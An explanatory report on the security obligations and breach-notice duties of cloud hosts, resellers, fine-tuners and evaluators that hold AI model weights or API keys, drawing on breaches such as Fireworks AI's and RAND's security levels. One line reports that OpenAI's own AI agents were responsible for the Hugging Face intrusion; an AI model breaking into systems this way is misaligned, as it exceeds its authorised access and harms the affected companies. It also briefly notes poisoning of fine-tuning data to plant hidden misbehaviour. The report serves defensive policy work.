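# Security duties and breach notice for companies that host, resell or adapt AI models

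## Who holds model weights and API access besides the developer

Companies that train large AI models seldom keep them only on their own machines. Cloud providers run copies for business customers, resellers pass requests along, other firms adapt models to special uses, and outside testers check them for dangerous abilities. A model's developer is the company that trained it and decides who else may hold or use it. A partner is any outside company to which the developer gives the model, or access to it, for such work. A thief who breaks into a partner's systems may find the same things the developer protects on its own. Security duties are the protections a partner must maintain against such intrusions, and breach notice is its duty to report one within a set time. Few of these duties are settled law for AI. How much a partner can reasonably be asked to do depends first on what it holds.

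### Weights, keys and fine-tuned versions

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The Coalition for Secure AI, in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), describes a model's knowledge as spread across all of these numbers, whereas ordinary software keeps sensitive information at particular places in memory. The weights are stored as a set of large files. Those of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, take up 1.5 terabytes. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, mainly organisations with a lot of server capacity can run them, though some developers report success on clusters of consumer graphics cards.

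Anyone with a model's weight files and the necessary hardware can run it without the developer. Developers of open-weight models publish these files, while developers of closed models withhold them and let outsiders use the model through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which takes in a request over the network and returns an answer. A program shows that it is authorized to use the API by sending a key, a long secret string, with each request. Cloud accounts use other credentials for the same purpose, such as service-account keys and session tokens.

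A fine-tuned version is a model that someone has trained further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's own support conversations. The result can be a complete new set of weights or a small file of adjustments that the host adds to the original model when running it (LoRA is the best-known method of this second kind). If the original model is public, a thief needs only the small file to run the fine-tuned version.

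An API provider can revoke a stolen key, after which requests using that key fail. Stolen weights can't be revoked, because a copied file works as well as the original and the thief can run it without contacting the developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023 and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta then had no technical means of taking them back.

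Someone who runs a private copy also escapes supervision. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that Google suspected an allegedly China-linked group of running open-weight models inside hijacked cloud accounts, where the companies that monitor commercial APIs could not see them. A person with the weights can also retrain the model. The maker of WormGPT, a tool for criminals, claimed to have fine-tuned an open model on malware material. Stolen closed weights would allow both unsupervised use and retraining, with a model that may be much stronger.

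Revoking a stolen key works only after somebody notices the theft. Google's threat researchers have studied underground services that resell stolen AI access. One thief who supplied such a service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). The same service announced several outages, probably because victims had noticed and revoked their keys. The key must also be revoked at the provider, because a customer who only replaces it in its own settings leaves the old one working, according to menow.fr's *Des accès à l'IA volés puis revendus*. Revocation also doesn't recover the answers the thief has already collected, which can be used for distillation, the training of a new model on another model's answers. Google told SecurityBrief US that coordinated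 distillation campaigns against its models now occur regularly, some with over 100 million prompts. A stolen key that stays active long enough can therefore help a thief imitate a model, though not copy it outright.

### The kinds of partner

A weight-holding partner stores or runs a copy of the weights on its machines, while an access-only partner has keys or accounts but no copy. Most of the companies below are clearly one or the other, but some hold weights for certain jobs and have only access for others.

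Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells several developers' models, is a cloud platform that holds model weights. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into what it calls a model deployment account, one for each developer in each region. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, Bedrock staff own and operate these accounts, and developers cannot enter them or see the logs, prompts and answers. This helps protect customers' privacy, but it also means that a developer would have to rely on AWS to learn of an intrusion there. A thief who got into the accounts could steal closed weights, perhaps those of more than one developer. AWS also depends on the makers of its chips, servers and the firmware inside them.

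However, the cloud company that sells access to a model may not hold its weights. AWS customers can also buy the Claude models through a second service, which Anthropic, their developer, operates itself. AWS handles login, audit logs and billing for that service, but customers' data goes outside the AWS boundary, as Anthropic explains in *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, Anthropic's staff run the service, and the customer chooses whether it runs on Microsoft's Azure machines or Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Anyone drafting duties for a cloud partner thus has to ask both whose machines the service runs on and whose staff run it.

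Some customers want to run their own copy of a model. Strictly, "on-premises" means on hardware in the customer's own building. Poolside, a developer of coding models, documents a similar set-up, in which new deployments on Amazon's cluster service can serve models from local graphics processors. In either case, the customer holds the model, its own prompts and any code it connects. Its suppliers are the cloud or hardware vendor and the makers of the software that manages the cluster, its storage and its access controls. A thief would get the same weights as from a cloud platform, quite possibly from an organisation with far less practice in guarding them. Companies outside the AI industry are already targets. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled a case in which extortionists took drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both.

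Inference companies run models, mostly open-weight ones, for paying customers. Fireworks AI offers hundreds of models and tools for fine-tuning them, according to Orrick's *Fireworks AI Closes Over $1.5 Billion in Series D Funding* (2026), so it holds public weights, customers' private fine-tunes and the datasets used to make them. It may also hold keys that customers gave it to connect their systems. In one of its two breaches in the autumn of 2026, intruders got in through an outside cloud provider that houses its servers, UNN reported in *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. A customer that owns a private fine-tune is in the same position as the developer of a closed model hosted by another company, because both keep something secret on machines they don't own.

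Fine-tuning is often a sideline of hosting, as at Fireworks, but a firm can also do it as contract work. To tune an open model, the firm needs the weights, the client's training examples and somewhere to store the result. It may never see the weights of a closed model, because the developer can let it submit examples through an API and keep the tuned model on the developer's own systems. The firm is then an access-only partner, though it still handles sensitive data. It usually relies on a rented computing cluster and on whoever prepares the examples. Theft of the examples exposes the client's business. An intruder might instead quietly alter them so that the finished model misbehaves only on certain inputs.

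A reseller holds no model weights but can still be a valuable target. OpenRouter gives customers one account for many models and forwards their requests to model developers and cloud platforms. It stores its own credentials with those companies, and customers may add theirs, which OpenRouter's *BYOK* page ("bring your own key") says it encrypts. These customer credentials include AWS secret keys and the private keys of Google service accounts. A thief could take many customers' credentials in one place, and some may give access to more than a model if the customer granted them broad rights. Companies can instead run gateway software themselves, but then they hold the collection of keys. In one case that Google's researchers describe, the attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway.

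An outside evaluator's access to a model depends on the test. METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks, is one of a small group of organisations that examine models for their developers. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access lets the evaluator send requests and read answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each word, and sometimes the right to fine-tune. White-box access covers the weights themselves. An evaluator with black-box access is an access-only partner, while one with white-box access may hold the whole model if it receives a copy rather than inspecting one on the developer's machines. Even an API key can give an evaluator more than it gives other partners, because evaluators test models before release and sometimes without their safeguards. The EU's voluntary code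 of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to give evaluators versions without safeguards where appropriate. Evaluators typically rely on suppliers of their own for a cloud account and the tools in which they run the tests.

Contractors fit this category least closely. Mixpanel supplied OpenAI with usage statistics until November 2025, when an intruder took the names, email addresses and rough locations of API users, but no passwords or keys, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. An attacker could use that information to trick users into giving up their keys. Another contractor, which helped to fine-tune Anthropic's models and relied on individual gig workers, left open a folder of guidance on which websites to draw on. Neither contractor is known to have lost weights or API access, but both still belong on a developer's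 list because the information they hold can help an attacker get them.

### One request, from the user to the weights

Suppose a traveller types a question into a small company's booking app, which reaches Claude through OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock. The app's server sends the question to OpenRouter with the company's OpenRouter key. OpenRouter checks the key and looks for AWS credentials that the company has provided. If there are none, or they fail, OpenRouter normally uses its own credentials. It forwards the question to AWS, which checks that the credentials allow the model to be invoked. Software inside the model deployment account then runs the question through the weights, and the answer returns by the same route.

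| Place | Secret stored there | What stops a thief who has copied it |
|---|---|---|
| The app's server | The company's OpenRouter key | OpenRouter revokes the key |
| OpenRouter | Its own cloud credentials and those of its customers | AWS, or whichever provider issued them, cancels each one |
| Bedrock's records | Prompts and answers, where settings or abuse checks lead AWS to keep them | Nothing |
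| The model deployment account | The weights, and access to the key that decrypts them | Nothing |

Some of these entries depend on choices that the traveller never sees. OpenRouter recommends that customers create a separate AWS identity with few permissions for its use, and a customer who gives it an administrator's credentials instead puts their whole cloud account at risk. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, customers choose for each region whether Bedrock keeps prompts and answers, although AWS reserves the right to store or review some of them when it looks for abuse. For the last row, Poolside offers a vendor's assurance that Bedrock encrypts models on disk, but this encryption does not help against an intruder who controls the software that decrypts the files. OpenRouter also reaches Claude through Anthropic's own service, where AWS supplies the credentials and Anthropic runs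 the model.

### Open weights and private fine-tunes on the same host

A company that hosts open-weight models has no reason to spend money on keeping the weights confidential, because anyone may download them. It does have a reason to keep customers' private fine-tunes, training data, prompts and keys confidential. An intrusion that Hugging Face, the largest public library of open models, reported in July 2026 illustrates the difference. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models.

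That second finding matters because integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the files, is as important for public weights as for private ones. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an attacker may change a few weights with little visible effect, but that past some threshold the model's behaviour can change drastically. A person who downloads an open model can compare its digital fingerprint with the one its developer published. A customer who calls the same model on a host's machines sees only the answers and has to rely on the host to run the right file. The customer also has to rely on the host for a private fine-tune, which may have no published fingerprint.

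Public and private files on a shared service are not fully separate. In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz showed that an attacker could upload a malicious model to a shared service and use it to attack other customers there, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the weaknesses. But a host that is careless about public models because they contain no secrets may give an attacker a way to reach private files.

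### Who pays for security and who bears the loss

The partner pays for its own security, but much of the damage from a breach falls on others. Suppose a control costs a host $1 million a year and saves it $200,000 in expected losses, but saves its customers, the developers and the public $5 million. A host that counts only its own losses will not buy the control, even though everyone affected, taken together, would be far better off if it did.

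Some cases fit the pattern, though they are anecdotes. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that a thief used the key of a three-person team in Mexico, raising its monthly Google bill from about $180 to $82,000 within two days. The team says Google offered no reduction. Da Costa reports in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers' License Data Through an AI Vendor* that after one of the Fireworks breaches, Uber, a customer, provided credit monitoring to its drivers. Whether Uber can recover the cost from Fireworks depends on their contract.

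Some careless partners do lose business. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel, and Notion, a maker of office software, cut its ties with Fireworks, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*. Yet after two breaches Fireworks was reportedly negotiating a funding round that could value it at $30–40 billion, up from $17.5 billion in July. This hardly suggests a severe penalty, though a valuation reflects growth more than security, so it does not prove that investors are indifferent. Customers also cannot penalise security failures they don't know about. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper by the British firm Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain, and 28% said their organisation had changed vendors over trust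 or compliance. These percentages are rough because the survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations.

The gap between what a host loses in a breach and what others lose is probably widest for closed weights. A host whose copy is stolen may lose a contract and some reputation. The developer loses control of a model that it spent heavily to train, and if criminals or a hostile state misuse the copy, the victims may be people who have never dealt with either company. The developer can cover its own losses in its contract with the host, but the public takes no part in negotiating that contract, and the developer has only a partial interest in bargaining on the public's behalf.

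## What recorded breaches at partners show

Public records of a few breaches at AI partners are detailed enough to reconstruct who knew what and when. The fullest covers Fireworks AI, an inference company that intruders broke into twice in October 2026. Three of its customers, Uber, Notion and the coding-tool company Cursor, have given their own accounts of what followed.

### Fireworks AI, October and November 2026

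In the first intrusion, someone used internal Fireworks credentials to read secrets that customers had stored for evaluation jobs, which are automated tests of a model. In the second, an intruder reached Fireworks' research and development machines through an outside cloud provider. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes Fireworks' bulletin of 9 November and Notion's notice to its customers, and *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) summarises the bulletin at more length. Uber's dates come from its notice to California's attorney general, as described in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* (Gil). Several of Notion's dates come from *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* (UA.News, 2026).

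| Date (2026) | Event | Origin of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the misuse of its internal credentials | Fireworks' bulletin, in Greig |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin | 杨 |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber that hackers have entered Uber's account | Uber's state filing, in Gil |
| 13 October | Uber determines that the hackers reached drivers' personal data | Uber's state filing, in Gil |
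| 23 October | Attackers break into the outside cloud provider | Fireworks' bulletin, in Greig |
| 24 October | The intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines, and Fireworks detects it the same day | Fireworks' bulletin, in Greig and 杨 |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion of an incident, which at first seems to involve only synthetic test data | Notion's notice, in Greig and UA.News |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects from Fireworks and deletes its files there | UA.News |
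| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that real customer data may be involved | Notion's notice, in Greig |
| 8 November | The list of Notion's affected data is final | UA.News |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes a wider bulletin, and Notion begins telling its customers | Greig and UA.News |
| 10 November | Date on Uber's notice about the drivers | Uber's state filing, in Gil |

Uber heard from Fireworks three days after the first discovery. Notion waited longer, but the published accounts don't establish which intrusion exposed its data. Counting from the second intrusion, Notion got its first warning after nine days and the warning about real customer data after 13. Counting from the first, the delays were 27 and 31 days. Investigators may have needed until November to work out whose files had been on which machines, so the delay doesn't prove that Fireworks withheld something it knew.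 But on 2 November Notion had to decide what to do based on a description that turned out to be wrong.

The public description of the breach also changed. Fireworks at first reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data, personal information or inference traffic, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Four days after the first bulletin, Uber had determined that its drivers' personal data was among the things taken. On 7 November, Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) still reported that Fireworks had found no sign of access to models or training data. Two days later, Fireworks added to the list of affected data billing information for customers generally and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". Claims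 Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links these additions to the inquiry into the first intrusion. A customer who concluded from the October bulletin that its private fine-tune was safe would have waited a month for the correction.

Fireworks' wording leaves unclear what an "incomplete" model is, and the severity of the loss depends on the answer. The word could refer to a checkpoint, a copy of the model that training software regularly saves partway through a run. A thief can load and run a checkpoint, and a late one may work almost as well as the finished model. "Incomplete" could also mean that some of the files were missing, in which case the rest could be useless.

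Notion lost transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant from fewer than 1% of its workspaces. Most carry no author's name or workspace number, according to UA.News, but they do contain whatever users typed, which could include passwords and keys. Fireworks says it has no evidence of leaked prompts or answers, which seems at odds with this loss. The explanation may be that Notion used Fireworks both for ordinary inference, where Fireworks keeps nothing by default, and to sort past conversations into categories for a statistics feature called Insights. The stolen transcripts relate to Insights. If Fireworks stored them as a dataset, its promise about inference traffic would not have covered them.

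Uber has not said how many drivers the theft affected nationwide. Gil counts 7,870 people in three states, with 3,430 in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island. Inc. Russia gives an unverified total of almost 150,000. Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks as soon as Fireworks told it of the breach, but its notice about the drivers is dated 32 days later, which accounts for most of the time they waited.

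Fireworks links the first intrusion to a financially motivated criminal group but, as of its November bulletin, had not said who was behind the second. Claims Journal cites an unnamed person for the claim that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files. The investigation was still running in mid-November and could find more, according to 杨.

### The key that Cursor gave to Fireworks

Cursor used Fireworks to train and run models, so it was a developer whose partner held model weights. To share data for this work, Cursor had given Fireworks a read-only key to a storage area, and an attacker obtained that key. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) dates Cursor's report on the incident to 13 November.

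The storage area held records of past sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025, and some of them contained working credentials. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, Cursor says the exposed records affected less than 0.05% of its users and the exposed credentials less than 0.01% of its customers. The attacker used those credentials to reach some of Cursor's internal services and take customer-support emails, contact details and source code that was not in production. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to place a tampered copy of an Anthropic coding extension in Cursor's online marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that mistakes in the malicious code and missing administrator rights limited the damage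 on most Windows and Mac computers.

A key that could only read one storage area at one supplier led, a few steps later, to malware under Anthropic's name on a platform that Anthropic doesn't run. The files contained secrets, and the key's read-only permission couldn't limit what the attacker did with them. Anthropic's own systems and its genuine extension were unaffected.

Cursor detected the misuse through its own monitoring. It revoked the Fireworks key and replaced exposed credentials, but the attacker already had the credential that could publish extensions. Rojas gives no date for any warning from Fireworks to Cursor. Cursor told the public about the tampered extension on 30 October, a day after it appeared, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor later added a second affected version to the warning, and disclosed the connection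 to Fireworks two weeks after the first notice. Inc. Russia reports that Cursor blocked the attacker's last known activity on 1 November.

### Other platforms in the same weeks

Fireworks was one of many AI developer platforms to have a security incident. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, a post for the security company Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine platforms that had disclosed incidents in October, and Wiz's count had reached 14 by 5 November. In several incidents, the thieves were after keys to AI models. Wiz found no shared software flaw and too little evidence to attribute all the intrusions to one group.

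One of these platforms, OpenCode, manages its users' keys for several model providers. Attackers breached it on 16 October, and OpenCode told affected users the next day. It also contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Some users still reported charges of more than $1,000. As of 20 October, OpenCode had not disclosed how the attackers got in.

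Northflank, a hosting platform, learned of its breach from Wiz, which alerted it on 30 October. It then told customers to assume that intruders had all the passwords and keys stored in their settings, and to replace them. It later confirmed that some users had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys. Its warning was much broader than Fireworks' first bulletin, which referred to a limited number of accounts. Some Northflank customers may have replaced keys that nobody had stolen, but that is a small burden compared with the losses of other victims. In two cases that Wiz traced, someone tested the stolen keys within half an hour but began using them heavily only four and seven days later, so even a rough early warning could have prevented much of the loss. Infobae reports that the usage in these two cases came to more than $100,000 at list prices.

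Most of the disclosures say when a company noticed a problem, but they often omit when the intruder got in. Nvidia's Brev, a service for renting graphics processors, is an exception. Read and McCarthy list its incident as running from 4 to 20 October. It was public by 2 November.

### Claude Mythos Preview, Mercor and LiteLLM

The most sensitive known case of access gained through another company involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. In April 2026, the press reported that unauthorised users had reached it through an outside vendor's environment. Anthropic said it was investigating.

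The reports also linked this access to an earlier breach at Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training material for AI developers, and linked that breach to a compromise of LiteLLM, the gateway software. If the reports are right, a compromise of free software led, through a contractor, to access to a restricted model. But the connection between Mercor's breach and the Mythos access comes from these reports, so it should carry less weight than the dates that Fireworks and its customers have published themselves.

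Nothing public indicates that the users obtained the weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it found out. But the reported chain of events would have been hard to prevent by contract. Anthropic can set terms for its own vendor, but a company that downloads open-source software such as LiteLLM usually has no agreement requiring the maintainers to warn it of a breach, let alone to warn its customers' customers.

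### The leaked models of Meta and Mistral

Complete weights have leaked from outside recipients at least twice. Meta's LLaMA appeared on BitTorrent in early March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face under another name. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a file's source.

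The leaked files were copies that the developers had handed over on purpose. Encryption and firewalls at the recipient do little against an employee who has permission to open the file. Breach notice played no recorded part, because the public could see the files as soon as someone posted them.

The Mistral and LLaMA leaks show that an approved recipient can be the source of a leak, and that the developer may learn of it at the same time as everyone else. If a recipient sold a copy privately, there would be no public sign of the leak. The two cases are a poor guide to how much damage the theft of a leading closed model would do today, because Mistral's was an older model and Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor a few months later.

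### Mixpanel, Hugging Face and a fault at Google

Mixpanel, OpenAI's former analytics supplier, found an intruder in its systems on 9 November 2025, according to ITPro. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not hand over the affected dataset until 25 November, 16 days after finding the intruder. Until then, OpenAI could not tell which of its API users to alert.

The information lost in the Mixpanel breach was of fairly low sensitivity, and OpenAI found no evidence of any effect on systems outside Mixpanel's. OpenAI still announced expanded security reviews across its suppliers and stricter security requirements for all partners.

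Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July 2026, having detected it earlier that week, while it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners or customers. The following week, OpenAI announced that its own AI agents had been responsible, according to Fortune (2026).

A host can also expose customers' data without an intruder. On 23 September 2025 Google discovered that its Vertex AI service, which offers other developers' models alongside Google's own, had sent some answers from certain third-party models to the wrong recipients. Google's own models were unaffected. It published a notice in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) 28 days later, on 21 October. A duty to report "unauthorised access" might not cover such a fault.

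### The cases compared

The table lists the intrusions and leaks for which at least some of these details are public. The number of days is the time from detection to the first notice, unless the entry gives another measure.

| Case | Entry point | Loss | Days to notice | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks and Uber | Fireworks' internal credentials | Drivers' personal data | 3 | Fireworks |
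| Fireworks and Notion | One of the two Fireworks intrusions | AI chat transcripts | 9 or 27 | Fireworks |
| Fireworks and Cursor | Key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Session records, credentials, internal files | Unknown | Cursor noticed the misuse |
| OpenCode | Undisclosed | Users' API keys | 1, counted from the attack | Unknown |
| Mixpanel and OpenAI | Mixpanel's systems | Names, email addresses and rough locations | 16, counted to the handover of the dataset | Mixpanel |
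| Hugging Face | Hugging Face's systems | Internal datasets and credentials | Same week | Hugging Face |
| Mythos Preview | A vendor's environment | Use of a restricted model | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee | Weights of an older model | No notice on record | Outsiders saw the file |
| LLaMA, 2023 | A copy meant for researchers | Complete weights | No notice on record | Outsiders saw the file |

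Averaging the days would be a mistake because the counts end at different events. Hugging Face told the public, Fireworks told customers individually, and Mixpanel's 16 days end with the delivery of a dataset. A single number for Notion would hide the gaps between the first warning on 2 November, the warning about real data on 6 November and the final list on 8 November. A partner could meet a short deadline for the first warning and still leave its customer without the information needed to act.

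In most intrusions where the discovery is documented, the breached company noticed first. In the two exceptions, an outside security firm alerted Northflank, and Cursor found the misuse of a key that Fireworks was supposed to protect. A notice deadline that starts when the partner discovers a breach doesn't help if the partner never discovers it, so customers have good reason to monitor how their own keys are used.

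The intruders mostly took credentials and data, while the complete weights on the list came from copies that the developers had given out. The closest case to an intruder stealing weights is that of the incomplete models at Fireworks. Criminals may prefer keys because they are small and easy to sell. Some thefts of weights may also have gone unnoticed, because the original files stay in place and the owner doesn't receive an unexpected bill.

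Nearly all the notices went to customers or to the public. OpenCode contacted three developers whose models could be accessed with its users' keys, and Mixpanel informed OpenAI about data on OpenAI's users. No case here documents a host telling the developer of a closed model that someone may have copied its weights, so the developer can't learn from past breaches how quickly a cloud platform would do that or how much detail it would give.

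### How common such breaches are

A handful of public cases can prove that a kind of breach happens, but not how often. Fourteen disclosures in about five weeks would be equally consistent with 14 breached platforms that all admitted it and with 140 breaches of which one in ten became public. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many companies hold weights or keys for others, and nobody publishes that count.

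Publicly known cases are unlikely to be typical. Uber filed notices with state authorities about stolen personal data, so the number of affected drivers in three states is public. A stolen model contains no driver's licence numbers, so its theft may not require such a notice, and its owner may prefer to keep quiet. Thefts also draw attention when they lead to large bills, malware on other people's computers or leaks on public sites, but a spy who copied a model and used it in private would cause none of these.

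Some of the 14 incidents of October 2026 may also share an attacker or have begun with credentials stolen in another, which would make them weaker evidence of the average platform's security than 14 unrelated incidents. The count may also be higher because Wiz was looking for victims, and it alerted at least one itself. Wiz sells security products, though its list relies largely on the platforms' own disclosures.

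For the same reasons, it is only mildly reassuring that no theft of a leading closed model's weights from a host has been confirmed. Such a theft may never have happened, but the companies best placed to detect one would often gain little from announcing it. Fireworks took a month to report publicly that intruders had reached any models.

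## Sorting partners by what a breach would cost

The breaches on record vary enormously in the damage they did. Mixpanel lost names and email addresses, while the LLaMA leak put a complete model permanently beyond Meta's control. A developer has to estimate how much damage a breach at a partner could do, and who would make the effort to cause one, before it writes security duties into that partner's contract.

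### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale of attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at each level should stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), restates the resources available to each class for one operation.

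| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
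| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

Insiders already have access to sensitive systems, so they belong to the SL3 class even though they have far less money and skill than a syndicate. The employee of a Mistral customer who leaked Mistral's model was such an insider. A partner that meets only SL2 may have little defence against a similar leak.

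To work out what each level requires, the RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing an employee. For most of them, the team found evidence of a past attack of that kind. The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. The team assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. For example, if a method scores 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for state agencies, its countermeasure first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods were feasible only for states. The team adjusted the lists in further rounds of consultation, partly to add backup layers of defence.

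The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Contract terms taken from the SL2 list therefore have much firmer support than terms taken from the SL4 list. RAND describes the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

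The levels also cover only the theft of weights. They apply directly to a weight-holding partner, and the team considered the case of a separate organisation running the model on its own premises. For an access-only partner, they mainly help identify the attacker it should expect.

From SL3 upwards, RAND expects an organisation's suppliers to be as secure as the organisation itself, because a thief can choose the easiest copy to steal. If a developer protects its weights at SL3 but gives a copy to a host at SL1, an amateur may be able to steal the model from the host.

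### Where developers stand now

The online commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. It says Anthropic has adopted one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and has made partial progress towards another. But it gives no method for the SL3 estimate and cites no audit. It also describes Anthropic's recent lapses, including the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, as signs of a low security baseline, which is hard to reconcile with an SL3 rating.

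In 2024, however, Nevo and colleagues listed urgent measures that leading developers had not yet fully put in place, including programmes against insider threats and limits on how many people can access weights, both of which are central to SL3. Most of the urgent measures were feasible within about a year, so developers may have caught up since. The upper limit is clearer. The SL5 Task Force, which works with decision-makers from the AI companies, says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice is below SL5. SL3 is thus a plausible guess about the leading developers, but a partner shouldn't accept it as fact for any one of them.

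Claims to have reached a security level are also hard to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that aligns its levels with RAND's goals and principles but not with the concrete measures. Two companies could therefore both claim SL3 after taking quite different measures. A contract that requires "SL3" without saying which measures count leaves the parties room to disagree about whether it has been met.

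### Four questions about each partner

A developer can sort its partners by asking four questions:

1. Does the partner hold weights, or only access?
2. How dangerous is the model without its safeguards?
3. How many other customers or secrets does one breach expose?
4. Can the developer cut off the access in minutes?

All four concern the size of the loss. They leave out the likelihood of a breach because it depends heavily on the controls the developer is about to require.

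A partner holds weights if a thief who copied everything on its machines could still run the model after the developer cancelled every key. Encrypted weights count if the machines can also decrypt them. Public weights don't count, but a customer's private fine-tune does.

The danger has to be judged as if the model had no safeguards, because someone who holds the weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Nevo and colleagues suggest considering what the model can do, whether that could threaten national security, and whether people can already get comparable abilities elsewhere. A model that was exceptional when a partner received it may therefore need less protection two years later. For an access-only partner, the danger depends on which version of the model its keys can reach, because an evaluator's key, unlike an ordinary one, may give access without the developer's safeguards.

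To count the other victims of a breach, the partner should list the keys, datasets and private models it stores for others, and what each key opens. A customer list is not enough, because one stored key can lead to others, as Cursor's did at Fireworks.

A developer has to run a test to find out how fast it can cut off access. It should measure the time from an alert to the last successful request, preferably at a weekend. A partner that stores keys issued by other companies may fail this test even if the developer cancels its own keys at once.

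Cutting off access to weights only helps while the theft is under way. At 10 gigabits per second, copying Kimi K3's 1.5 terabytes would take 20 minutes. At one megabyte per second it would take more than 17 days, which gives the host a realistic chance to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme meant to slow a covert theft in this way, from minutes or hours to days or years.

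The developer and the partner each have only part of the information needed to judge how much harm a breach would do. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, assigns a risk task to whichever company has substantially more information or capability for it than others in the chain. By that principle, the developer should assess the model's danger, and the partner should count its own customers and secrets.

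### Four tiers, as an illustration

A developer could use the answers to sort partners into the four tiers below, which are illustrative and not in any law or standard. An access-only partner belongs in a higher tier if a breach would expose many other organisations, if its keys give access to a dangerous model with reduced safeguards, or if the developer can't cut off its access in minutes.

| Tier | Access-only partners | Weight-holding partners | Attacker to plan for |
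|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None of the three applies | None | Amateurs (SL1) |
| 2 | One applies | Modest model, few others exposed | Professional opportunists (SL2) |
| 3 | Two or three apply | Modest model, many others exposed | Crime syndicates and insiders (SL3) |
| 4 | None | Model that is dangerous without safeguards | Leading state agencies (SL4) |

A company like Fireworks, which holds private fine-tunes for many customers, would be in Tier 3 even if every original model on its machines were public.

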